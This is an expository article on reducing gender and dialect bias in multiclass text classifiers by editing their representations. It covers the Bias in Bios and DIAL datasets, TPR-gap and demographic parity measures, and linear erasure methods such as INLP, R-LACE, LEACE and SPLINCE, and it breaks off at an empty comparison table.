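# Reducing bias in multiclass classifiers by editing their learned representations

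## Occupation classifiers, protected attributes and edited representations

An occupation classifier is a program that reads a text about a person and picks that person's job from a fixed list. Such programs are useful to recruiters because much of what people publish about their careers is free text. However, a classifier can recognise members of one group less reliably than members of another, for example by identifying male surgeons correctly more often than female ones. One remedy leaves the text unchanged and edits its representation, the list of numbers a model produces from it. Some of these edits add or subtract an average, while others need a separate neural network. The main question is whether the neural networks are worth the extra computation, and the answer may depend on whether anyone retrains the classifier after the edit.

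### From a biography to a prediction

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the task with an invented registered nurse called Nancy Lee. The researchers remove the first sentence of her biography, which names her occupation. The remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. From this text, the classifier must pick "nurse" out of 28 occupations.

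It does so in two steps. An encoder first turns the text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that researchers call the text's representation. The simplest encoder, a "bag of words", has one position for every word in the vocabulary and writes a 1 there if the word occurs in the text and a 0 if it doesn't. Another averages ready-made vectors for the individual words. Newer studies take the vector from a language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, produces 768 numbers per text, and the larger DeepSeek-LLM-7B produces 4,096 (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*).

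The classifier proper comes second. In its simplest form it holds one list of weights, w_k, and one constant, b_k, for each occupation k. It multiplies every number in the vector x by the matching weight and adds up the results:

score_k = w_k · x + b_k

The classifier scores each of 28 occupations, which are the classes, and predicts the one with the highest score. Gender is the protected attribute, a property on which the prediction should not unfairly depend. Its values divide people into groups.

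Gender affects the scores through the weights. Suppose most nurses in the training data are women and most surgeons are men. Any feature of the vector that correlates with being a woman then helps to predict "nurse", and training will tend to give it a positive weight for nurses and a negative one for surgeons. This lowers a female surgeon's score for "surgeon", even if her biography describes the same surgical work as a man's.

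De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the obvious fix of deleting the pronouns. They removed each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. For this test they drew equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation didn't help predict gender and guessing would score 50%. The bag-of-words classifier reached 65.5%, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order, reached 68.2%. Among the strongest predictors were "women", "husband" and "mother". The network that predicted occupations also put more weight on the word "women" once the pronouns were removed. Removing every such word isn't practical because many ordinary words correlate slightly with gender.

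Gender information in the vector is not always harmful. For some occupations, the same network gave weight to the word "women" and still recognised both groups about equally well.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

Most of the multiclass evidence comes from a collection of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues built. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with something like a name followed by "is a" and a job title. Sixteen snapshots of the archive from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations. The median biography is 72 words and punctuation marks long. The number of biographies differs slightly in later studies. For example, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used 393,423 because some of the pages had gone offline.

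The occupations differ greatly in size. There are 1,406 rappers and 118,400 professors, who make up about 30% of the total, partly because the researchers merged professors of every subject into one class. A program that always answered "professor" would be right about 30% of the time, and high overall accuracy can hide poor results in the small classes. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, a study of language models that train on machine-written text, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) avoided this problem by reducing the collection to 27,752 biographies, with equal numbers in each occupation. Most of the work on editing representations keeps the imbalance.

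The gender labels, which come from the pronouns in the text, are much closer to even, at 53.7% male and 46.3% female in the version that Akbari and colleagues used. Since people usually write such biographies themselves, or have someone who knows them do it, De-Arteaga and colleagues take the pronoun as a likely sign of how the person identifies. They also say that a two-valued label "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". A result on this dataset can show that a classifier treats the women and men in it more alike, but not how it treats non-binary people, who have no label of their own.

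Nearly all later work starts from what the 2019 study found about the two labelled groups. In the held-out test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier, with names and pronouns left in, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. This difference of 16.5 percentage points is called the true positive rate gap, or TPR gap. If a recruiter had contacted everyone the classifier correctly identified as a surgeon, only 11.6% of those people would have been women, compared with 14.6% of all surgeons in the test data.

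Across the 28 occupations, as with surgeons, the classifier tended to miss people of whichever gender was scarce in the occupation. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the encoder. Removing names and pronouns made the gaps smaller and left accuracy about the same, but the correlation only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds of selection in which the people correctly recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority's share shrank from round to round. No real labour market works quite like that, but the simulation shows how a modest gap can build up.

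The 2019 study offers two explanations for the gender information that remains after pronouns are removed. Women and men may describe the same work in different words, or they may specialise in different areas of an occupation. If only the wording differs, editing the vectors could in principle remove the difference without lowering accuracy. If the specialisms differ, some of the information that reveals gender also helps to identify the occupation, so removing it may lower accuracy. The study doesn't settle which explanation matters more.

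### The DIAL tweets

Many of the same papers use a second dataset, usually called DIAL. It comes from a collection of 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). The researchers used Twitter's location data to match each tweet to a US census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, whose racial make-up they knew. They then fitted a statistical model that used the make-up of the places an author tweeted from and the words of each tweet to estimate how closely the tweet resembled African-American English.

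Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used two classification tasks. In the sentiment task, the classifier predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad. The researchers labeled each tweet by its emojis, then deleted the emojis from the text. In the mention task, the classifier predicts whether the tweet originally addressed another user. They kept only tweets whose dialect label had a confidence above 80%, and used African-American English as a proxy for Black authors and Standard American English for white authors.

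Dialect is a loose stand-in for race. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures "a rough proxy" and point out that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African-American. The words of a tweet also help to determine its label, so a classifier that "recovers race" from the text is to some extent relearning the rule that produced the label. "Dialect" is a more accurate name for this attribute than "race", which papers often use, and a smaller gap on DIAL means that a classifier treats tweets in two dialects more alike.

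DIAL is useful because researchers can control how dialect and sentiment are mixed. Elazar and Goldberg first balanced the data so that dialect did not predict sentiment. They trained an encoder only on sentiment, but a second classifier could still predict dialect from the encoder's vectors 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they skewed the data so that dialect and sentiment were correlated, the second classifier's accuracy rose to 73.5%. An encoder can therefore store information about a protected attribute that doesn't help with its task, and it stores more when the attribute does help.

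However, both tasks have only two classes, so DIAL is useful for comparison but cannot replace multiclass evidence. If the classifier mislabels a happy tweet, the only other label is sad. A linear classifier's decision between two classes depends on one direction in the vector space, the difference between the two lists of weights. With 28 occupations there can be 27 independent differences, and a surgeon may be misclassified as a physician, a nurse or a professor. An edit that works well on the single boundary between two classes might still fail at some of the boundaries between 28 occupations.

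### Linear and nonlinear classifiers

The classifier that scored Nancy Lee's biography is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. If each text is treated as a point in space, the boundary between any two classes is flat, so it is a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network with at least one hidden layer between the input and the scores, can have curved boundaries. For example, it can use a circle to perfectly separate a disc of points from a ring of points around it, which no straight line can do.

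Many edits rely on the mean and covariance of each group. The mean μ_g of group g is the average of its vectors x, which is the centre of its cloud of points. The covariance Σ_g is the average of (x − μ_g)(x − μ_g)ᵀ, a square table with one row and one column for each number in the vector. It describes the cloud's shape by recording how widely each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. The disc and the ring have the same mean but different covariances, because they share a centre but differ in spread. Two clouds can also have the same mean and covariance and still differ in finer detail. For BERT's 768 numbers, the mean has 768 entries and the covariance has 295,296 distinct ones, so matching covariances requires much more data than matching means.

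Linear methods can leave much of the information about an attribute behind, as Ravfogel and colleagues showed in an experiment on single words. They used a linear form of concept erasure, which changes vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict an attribute from them. Before the edit, a linear classifier distinguished male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After it, the same kind of classifier was 49.3% accurate, which is about chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer was still 85.0% accurate.

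Whether nonlinear edits are needed depends on which classifier will use the edited vectors. Many neural classifiers end in a linear layer, and Ravfogel and colleagues designed their method for that layer. A linear layer cannot draw a curved boundary, so it cannot use information that only a curved boundary would capture. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the protection does not hold if a nonlinear classifier uses the edited vectors.

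### Three ways to use an edit

The first way is to retrain the last layer. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with a network they trained to predict the sentiment of tweets. They split it into an encoder and a linear last layer, and edit the vectors that pass between the two. The edit removes some information, so the old last layer may do badly on the edited vectors. They therefore keep the encoder fixed and refit the last layer. This helps accuracy because the new layer can adapt to the edit, but it can also use any trace of the protected attribute that the edit missed. For the biographies, they use ready-made vectors, such as BERT's, and a linear classifier predicts the occupation from them.

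Sometimes nobody can retrain the classifier, for example because it belongs to another company, so the edited vectors have to work with a classifier trained on the original ones. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tests this on the biographies by converting women's vectors into male-looking ones and passing them to an occupation classifier trained only on unedited vectors. Each edited vector must contain as many numbers as the original and lie in a region that the classifier can handle. The paper's method compresses each vector into a code of 512 numbers, so a second network has to expand the code before it can be passed to a classifier built for BERT's 768. An edit that moves only the women's vectors also requires someone to know, for every new biography, whether its subject is a woman.

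The third use applies the edit only to the training data. For each training vector, one estimates the vector that the same text would have had if the person's gender were different (a counterfactual representation), gives it the same occupation label, and adds it to the set. Nancy Lee would appear twice, as herself and as an estimated male counterpart, both labelled as nurses. If every biography gets such a counterpart, each occupation has equal numbers of female and male vectors, and gender on its own no longer helps to predict the occupation. The classifier trained on this larger set is applied to unedited representations of new biographies, so its users don't need to know the subject's gender. The method depends on accurate estimates, because the classifier also learns from their errors, for example if the male counterpart differs from Nancy Lee in more than gender or still carries traces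 of her gender.

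## Measuring bias across many classes

To test whether an edit has worked, researchers measure how unequally a classifier treats women and men across 28 occupations, usually as a single number. They can calculate this number in several ways, and an edit that does well on one measure can do poorly on another. Papers also sometimes use the same name for different measures.

### The TPR gap and its summaries

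A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) for a class is the share of the class's true members that it recognises. The TPR gap for class k is the difference between the two groups' rates:

gap_k = TPR_women,k − TPR_men,k

For the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, the gap was 0.545 − 0.710 = −0.165. The minus sign means that the classifier missed a larger share of the women than of the men.

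A classifier with 28 classes has 28 gaps. The usual summary is the root mean square (RMS), which squares each gap, averages the squares over all K classes and takes the square root:

RMS TPR gap = √((gap_1² + gap_2² + … + gap_K²) / K)

Suppose a classifier has three classes, with gaps of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.02. The squares are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.0004, their average is 0.0335, and the square root of that average is 0.18. The table compares this value with three other summaries of the same gaps. The last column gives the same four summaries for a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the 28 gaps that Proskurina and colleagues reported. Those gaps are men's rates minus women's. The model only had to choose between the true occupation and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician, so its gaps are not comparable with those of a classifier that chooses among all 28 occupations.

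| Summary | Three-class example | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| RMS gap | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Largest absolute gap | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the signed mean, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so gaps of 0.30 and −0.30 would average to zero. This is a serious flaw for biographies, because the gaps in mostly male and mostly female occupations tend to have opposite signs.

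The mean absolute gap ignores signs, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel, but one large gap can give the same result as several moderate ones. Three gaps of 0.14 would have the same mean as the example, 0.14, but their RMS would be 0.14 rather than 0.18, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, three occupations (pastor, model and professor) account for 73% of the sum of the squared gaps. The RMS alone doesn't show this, or which gender the model recognised less often.

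The largest gap measures only the worst class. It is 0.30 in both columns of the table, although the mean absolute gap is twice as large in the three-class example. The RMS, by contrast, can hide a large gap among many small ones. If one of 28 occupations has a gap of 0.30 and the others have none, the RMS is 0.057. A classifier with a gap of 0.06 in every occupation would have a slightly higher RMS.

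A score described as an "average squared gap" may actually be the square root of that average. Proskurina and colleagues define their overall score as an average squared gap, which would be 106 for Qwen2.5-0.5B with gaps in percentage points. They report the square root, 10.32, and call it an RMS in their appendix.

### Rare classes and equally poor results

The RMS gives every class the same weight, so the few rappers in Bias in Bios count as much as the many professors. This prevents the professors from dominating the result, but it also gives full weight to the gaps for rare classes, which are the least certain. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep a quarter of the biographies for testing, which leaves about 350 rappers. In Proskurina and colleagues' test data, about one rapper in ten is a woman, so a test set of this size would contain about 34 female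 rappers. If the classifier's real TPR for them is 70%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 8 percentage points by chance. For the 13,000 or more female professors, the typical error is about 0.4 points.

These errors tend to push the RMS up. Chance errors partly cancel in a signed mean, but squares are never negative, so even a classifier with no real gaps would score above zero. The margins of error in papers may not account for this. Saillenfest and Lemberger repeat each evaluation five times on the same split of the data, which shows how much the results vary between runs but not how much they would change with a different set of female rappers.

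A low RMS also doesn't mean that the classifier works well for anyone. A program that always answers "professor" recognises every professor and nobody else, so all 28 of its gaps are zero. An edit could close the gap for surgeons by lowering the men's rate from 71% to 54.5%, without helping the women. An RMS is therefore hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy and, ideally, each group's TPRs.

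### Whether the gaps follow the share of women

Another measure is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a high correlation, and Saillenfest and Lemberger found a similar one, 0.84, for a neural classifier that used unedited BERT vectors.

The correlation depends on the pattern of the gaps but not on their size. If women made up 90%, 20% and 50% of the three classes in the earlier example, the correlation would be 0.99. Dividing every gap by ten would cut the RMS to 0.018 and leave the correlation at 0.99.

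The correlation can also fall while the RMS gap barely changes, as it did with Saillenfest and Lemberger's erasure method, LEOPARD, which removes a chosen number of dimensions from the vectors. When LEOPARD kept 350 of BERT's 768 dimensions, the RMS gap was 0.104 and the correlation was 0.27. When it kept 250, the RMS gap was 0.106 and the correlation was 0.13. The remaining gaps were about as large as before but were less related to which gender was scarce.

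### More than two groups

A simple difference only works for two groups. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, needed a measure for attributes with more values, such as country. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had a high enough score to count as helpful, and compared authors from five countries. For each class, they take the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs and double it:

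gap_k = 2 × standard deviation of (TPR_1,k, TPR_2,k, …)

They then take the RMS over the classes as before. Doubling the standard deviation makes the result equal the ordinary gap when there are two groups. For example, the surgeons' rates of 0.545 and 0.710 are each 0.0825 from their average, so the standard deviation is 0.0825 and twice that is 0.165. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the gap between the five countries was 11.5 percentage points before erasure, averaged over three language models.

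This measure can understate the harm to a single group. If a classifier recognises 70% of the true members in four groups and 50% in a fifth, the measure is 0.16, although the fifth group's rate is 0.20 lower than the others'. With nine groups at 70% and one at 50%, the measure falls to 0.12. It also gives every group equal weight regardless of size, so small groups add noise, just as rare classes do. In the test data from Stack Exchange's English-language site, the largest country group has 1,671 answers and the smallest has 118.

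### Demographic parity

The demographic parity difference leaves out the true class altogether. It compares how often the classifier predicts each class for women and for men:

demographic parity difference = Σ_k |P(predicts k | woman) − P(predicts k | man)|

The demographic parity measure is zero only if the classifier predicts each occupation at the same rate for both groups. A perfect classifier would have no TPR gaps on the biographies but would still score above zero on this measure, because the women and men in them hold different jobs. Saillenfest and Lemberger report demographic parity partly because they think the TPR gap may be a poor measure when class and attribute are strongly correlated, since strong debiasing would then reduce accuracy. But that objection applies at least as much to demographic parity, which penalizes even correct predictions.

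Papers also report the measure on different scales. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), a paper on a nonlinear erasure method, reports a demographic parity difference of 0.572 for a classifier trained on unedited BERT vectors. The formula in its appendix shows that this is the sum of the differences for the 28 occupations, and their average would be 0.020. The sum is at most 2, which happens if the classifier never predicts the same occupation for a woman as for a man, so the average can't exceed 2/28, or 0.071.

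Half the sum, here 0.286, is the total variation distance. One would have to change the predictions for 28.6% of the women to give them the same mix of predicted occupations as the men. With two classes, this distance is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier predicts one of the classes. On the DIAL tweets, for example, Saillenfest reports a sum of 0.269 before any edit, so the share of tweets the classifier labels "happy" differs by about 13 percentage points between the two dialects.

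Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, use the total variation distance for Bias in Bios but call it a demographic parity gap. They gave 30,000 of the biographies to 16 openly available language models with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters. For each biography, the models had to choose from a list of 28 occupations, with no worked examples. The table shows six of the models.

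| Model | Accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 66.9% | 27.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5% |

The gaps don't consistently rise or fall with accuracy. Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-2B are almost equally accurate, but their gaps differ by 7 percentage points. Gemma2-9B, the most accurate of the 16 models, has a gap near the middle of the range. On the same scale, the classifier in the MUtE paper has a gap of 28.6%, about 5 points more than Gemma2-9B. Comparing the published figures directly, 0.572 for the MUtE classifier and 23.5% for Gemma2-9B, would make the MUtE gap seem more than twice as large.

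To choose a single model, Kher and colleagues scored each one by its accuracy minus λ times its gap, where λ is the weight the user gives to fairness. Only three of the 16 models ever score highest. Gemma2-9B does so until λ reaches about 2.8, where one point of gap counts as much as 2.8 points of accuracy. Qwen3-8B then scores highest until about 5.1, and SmolLM2-1.7B does above that. But SmolLM2-1.7B is right less often than a program that always answers "professor", which would be 30.0% accurate on these biographies and have no gap. When fairness has a very high weight, this kind of score can favour a nearly useless model.

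### Leakage and the strength of the probe

All the measures so far concern a classifier's predictions, whereas leakage concerns its representations. Researchers measure leakage by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from the representations, then comparing its accuracy with that of a constant guess. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's data, always guessing "man" is right 53.5% of the time, while their probe identified gender from unedited BERT representations with 99.4% accuracy.

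High leakage doesn't necessarily mean unequal predictions. A classifier that always answers "professor" treats women and men identically, even if their gender can be predicted almost perfectly from its input. Determining how closely leakage and unfairness are correlated in real classifiers requires experiments.

When a probe does no better than guessing, the attribute may be gone or the probe may be too weak to find it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on single words, a neural network could still detect the attribute when a linear probe could not. A leakage figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the type of probe used.

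Two ways of scoring the same kind of probe can also rank erasure methods differently. As well as accuracy, Saillenfest and Lemberger report the minimum description length, which reflects how hard it is for a probe to learn the attribute. It is roughly the number of bits needed to send the gender labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that are easy to learn from the vectors take fewer bits, so a longer description length suggests better erasure. After LEOPARD reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions, the probe was 54.1% accurate and the description length was 193.5 kilobits. After FaRM, a method that edits vectors with a neural network, the figures were 58.8% and 236.9 kilobits. LEOPARD therefore did better than FaRM on accuracy, where lower is better, but worse on description length.

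Even a neural probe can miss information that affects predictions, as the results for MUtE show. On vectors edited with this method, Saillenfest's neural probe was 53.2% accurate, no better than always guessing "man". But an occupation classifier trained on the same edited vectors had a demographic parity difference of 0.391. Its predictions must therefore reveal something about gender, because some occupations come up more often for women and others for men. If 53.5% of the people are men, someone who sees only the predicted occupations and makes the best possible guess about gender will be right with probability

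½ + ½ Σ_k |0.535 × P(predicts k | man) − 0.465 × P(predicts k | woman)|

With a demographic parity difference of 0.391, this is at least ½ + ½ × (0.391/2 − 0.07), or about 56%. The edited vectors must contain at least as much information about gender as the predictions the classifier made from them. The probe did not detect this information, even though it was the same type of neural network as the occupation classifier.

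## Linear erasure and how it works

A linear erasure method multiplies every vector by the same matrix, so that a linear classifier can no longer distinguish women's vectors from men's. Fitting the matrix requires texts with gender labels, but it can then be applied to a new biography without knowing the subject's gender. The methods differ in how they compute the matrix, and the simplest uses only the mean vector of each group.

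### Projecting out one direction

Suppose that a direction w, scaled to length 1, captures gender. The product w · x measures how far a vector x extends along w, and subtracting that part removes it:

x′ = x − (w · x) w

This edit is an orthogonal projection, which moves each vector by the shortest route onto the flat surface at right angles to w. A classifier can no longer use w, because every edited vector has the same value, zero, along it.

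Early work on word vectors chose the directions to remove by hand, for instance by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". Directions chosen this way miss much of the gender information. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten of them in their 2020 experiment on single words, a linear classifier still separated male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions learned from the data reduced the accuracy to 54.4%.

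Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, instead set w to the difference between the group means, μ_women − μ_men, and project it out, which gives both groups the same mean. This method, called mean projection, requires no training, only two averages and a subtraction. An attribute with n values needs n − 1 projections.

### INLP

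Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from the 2020 paper, learns its directions one at a time:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights give a direction w.
2. Project w out of every vector, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

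For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension. On the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 100 rounds for bags of words, 150 for summed word vectors and 300 for BERT, whose vectors start with only 768 dimensions.

For this dataset, they also changed the method to train the gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen occupation in each round. They did this because the TPR gap compares women and men within an occupation, and gender can be undetectable across all the biographies together but still detectable among the nurses alone.

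A small example shows why INLP can need more rounds than there are directions to remove. Suppose each vector has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. There are equally many women and men, the women's mean is (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0). The covariance of all the vectors together is

Σ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]

so x₁ has variance 3, x₂ has variance 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. Both groups average zero on x₂, so x₂ alone is no help to a linear predictor of gender. But x₂ does help to predict the part of x₁ that has nothing to do with gender, and the best least-squares predictor subtracts it. Its score is (x₁ − x₂)/2.

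INLP would then remove the direction (1, −1), which moves the group means to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). These still differ, so a second round removes (1, 1), and every vector becomes (0, 0). Mean projection removes (1, 0) and leaves x₂ intact.

Some of INLP's later rounds may do little more than delete directions at random. INLP raised the correlation between the word vectors and human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with random projections, they got the same improvement as INLP, which suggests that the improvement did not come from removing gender.

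### R-LACE

INLP finds the best predictor of gender and removes its direction, without asking how well the next predictor will do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look directly for the projection that leaves even the best linear predictor with a high loss. They write this as a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ loss(zₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

Here zₙ is the gender label of text n, θ holds the predictor's weights, and P is an orthogonal projection that removes k directions. The user chooses k, ideally the smallest number that works.

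When the loss is squared error, the paper solves the game exactly. The direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the label. For two groups, this direction is the line between their means, so the solution is again mean projection. INLP starts from the weights of the best predictor, which generally point in a different direction, as in the example above.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" gives no exact formula for P for classification losses, and searching for P is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The paper's method, R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed"), therefore searches a larger set that contains all these averages. The set consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions, lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. R-LACE alternates between improving the gender predictor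 and changing the matrix to make the predictor worse. After each change, it moves the matrix to the nearest one in the set.

On BERT's vectors for the biographies, removing one R-LACE direction cut a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the level of guessing. One round of INLP left accuracy at 99.0%, and INLP needed about 100 rounds to match R-LACE's result. A linear method can therefore hide gender from a linear probe by removing one direction, even though many directions help to predict it. The 2020 paper had suggested that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

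### Why equal means are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a set of vectors has linear guardedness for an attribute if and only if every group has the same mean vector, so the effect is not specific to BERT or the biographies.

In the theorem, linear guardedness means that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor has the form b + w · x, and a loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Most losses used in training are convex, including squared error and log loss.

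One half of the proof starts with equal group means and any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, giving every woman the women's average prediction would not increase the average loss on the women. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction for the women's mean vector. The same is true of the men, whose mean vector is identical, so both groups have the same average prediction. Predicting that number for everyone would therefore do at least as well, so the linear predictor cannot beat a constant.

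For the other half, suppose that no linear predictor beats a constant under log loss. Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women, which is then the best constant guess. At this guess, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero, because otherwise a small change in the weights would lower the loss. The slope is

E[(p − z) x] = p(1 − p)(μ_men − μ_women)

where E stands for the average over all texts. It is zero only if the two means are equal.

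The theorem also gives a simple test for any linear edit. The covariance between the vectors and the gender label, Σ_XZ, is p(1 − p)(μ_women − μ_men). Multiplying the vectors by a matrix P gives linear guardedness exactly when

P Σ_XZ = 0

which means that P must turn the difference between the group means into zero. Mean projection passes this test, although its inventors had not proved that it guarded the attribute. With k groups, the edit never needs to remove more than k − 1 directions. For example, Belrose and colleagues erased a word's part of speech, with 18 possible values, from BERT's vectors by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a linear classifier better than guessing.

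The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy, so a classifier can sometimes be more accurate than guessing even when the means are equal. Suppose that, along some direction, ten men are all at 0, nine women are at 1 and one woman is at −9. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 people correctly. Training with log loss would not find this cut-off, because the penalty for the woman at −9 would be too large. The 2020 paper defined guardedness by accuracy, so these vectors would fail its definition but satisfy the one in the theorem. Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed this weakness of means and proposed a version based on a kind of median, which outliers affect less. Finding this median takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

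The edit makes the means exactly equal only in the data used to fit it. Some difference remains in new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the attribute is easy to detect before the edit, the square of this difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, once all directions are put on the same scale. This ratio is 0.003 for BERT and the 255,710 training biographies in the 2020 study. It would be much larger for a model with thousands of dimensions and only a few thousand labelled texts.

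### LEACE

Many matrices satisfy P Σ_XZ = 0, including the one that turns every vector into zero. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and the edited vector. Belrose and colleagues derived a formula for it:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_{WΣ_XZ} W (x − E[X])

E[X] is the mean of all the vectors, and W = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺ is a whitening matrix computed from their covariance, Σ_XX. The ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse wherever one exists. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the mean from x, then whitens the result by rescaling the space so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. P_{WΣ_XZ} keeps only the part along the whitened gender direction. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

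With two groups and an invertible covariance, the formula becomes simpler. Let δ be the difference between the group means and μ the overall mean:

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

In the earlier example, δ is (2, 0), μ is (0, 0) and Σ⁻¹ is [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]. LEACE therefore subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0), which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂).

Orthogonal projection changes the vector (3, 1) to (0, 1), a squared change of 9, while LEACE changes it to (1, 1), a squared change of 4. In this dataset, the least-squares prediction of x₁ from x₂ is x₂ itself, which has the same mean in both groups. LEACE can therefore keep the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts without bringing back a difference between the group means. Averaged over all vectors, the squared change is 3 for orthogonal projection and 2 for LEACE.

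Both edits move each point parallel to the line between the group means. Orthogonal projection moves the points to the line x₁ = 0 by the shortest route, but the theorem doesn't require them to end up on that line. LEACE moves them to the line x₁ = x₂, which is closer on average. This is an oblique projection, because the points reach the line at a slant.

The stopping place can matter a lot if the rest of the model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information before every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model, without retraining it. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method called spectral attribute removal (SAL), which is the same as mean projection when there are two groups. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Erasing at every layer is a much harsher edit than changing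 one vector per biography, but the results show that two edits can both guarantee linear guardedness and do very different amounts of damage.

One drawback of LEACE is that its oblique projection can make a vector longer. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). When the researchers edited many layers in turn, the vectors in some models grew until the calculation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance. Any such blend still gives the groups equal means.

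LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE on the biographies, since it needs only means, covariances and some matrix algebra. If someone knows each person's gender, they can make an even smaller edit by shifting each group by a constant so that its mean matches the overall mean. In the example, the average squared change is only 1.

### SPLINCE

LEACE does not account for the task the vectors will be used for. If most nurses are women, the difference between the mean vectors for women and men partly reflects the difference between nurses and other people, so removing it also removes some information about occupation. Even the smallest overall edit can damage the directions an occupation classifier relies on most.

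Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to protect those directions. They presented their method at the NeurIPS conference under the name SPLINCE, for "simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation". It makes the smallest average squared change that satisfies both

P Σ_XZ = 0 and P Σ_XY = Σ_XY

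where Σ_XY is the covariance between the vectors and the task labels, such as occupations. The first condition makes the women's and men's means equal. The second amounts to leaving the mean vector of every occupation where it was, because the covariance with an occupation's label is that occupation's share of the data times the distance of its mean from the overall mean.

For centred vectors the solution is

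P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

W is the same whitening matrix as before. The columns of U span all the whitened directions orthogonal to the gender direction. The columns of V span the whitened task directions and every direction orthogonal to both gender and task. The edit whitens the vectors, removes the gender direction by projecting them along it onto the space spanned by V, and undoes the whitening.

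Suppose that in the running example the covariance with a task label is (1, 0.5). The table compares the three edits.

| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | (3, 1) becomes | Average squared change | Task covariance after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
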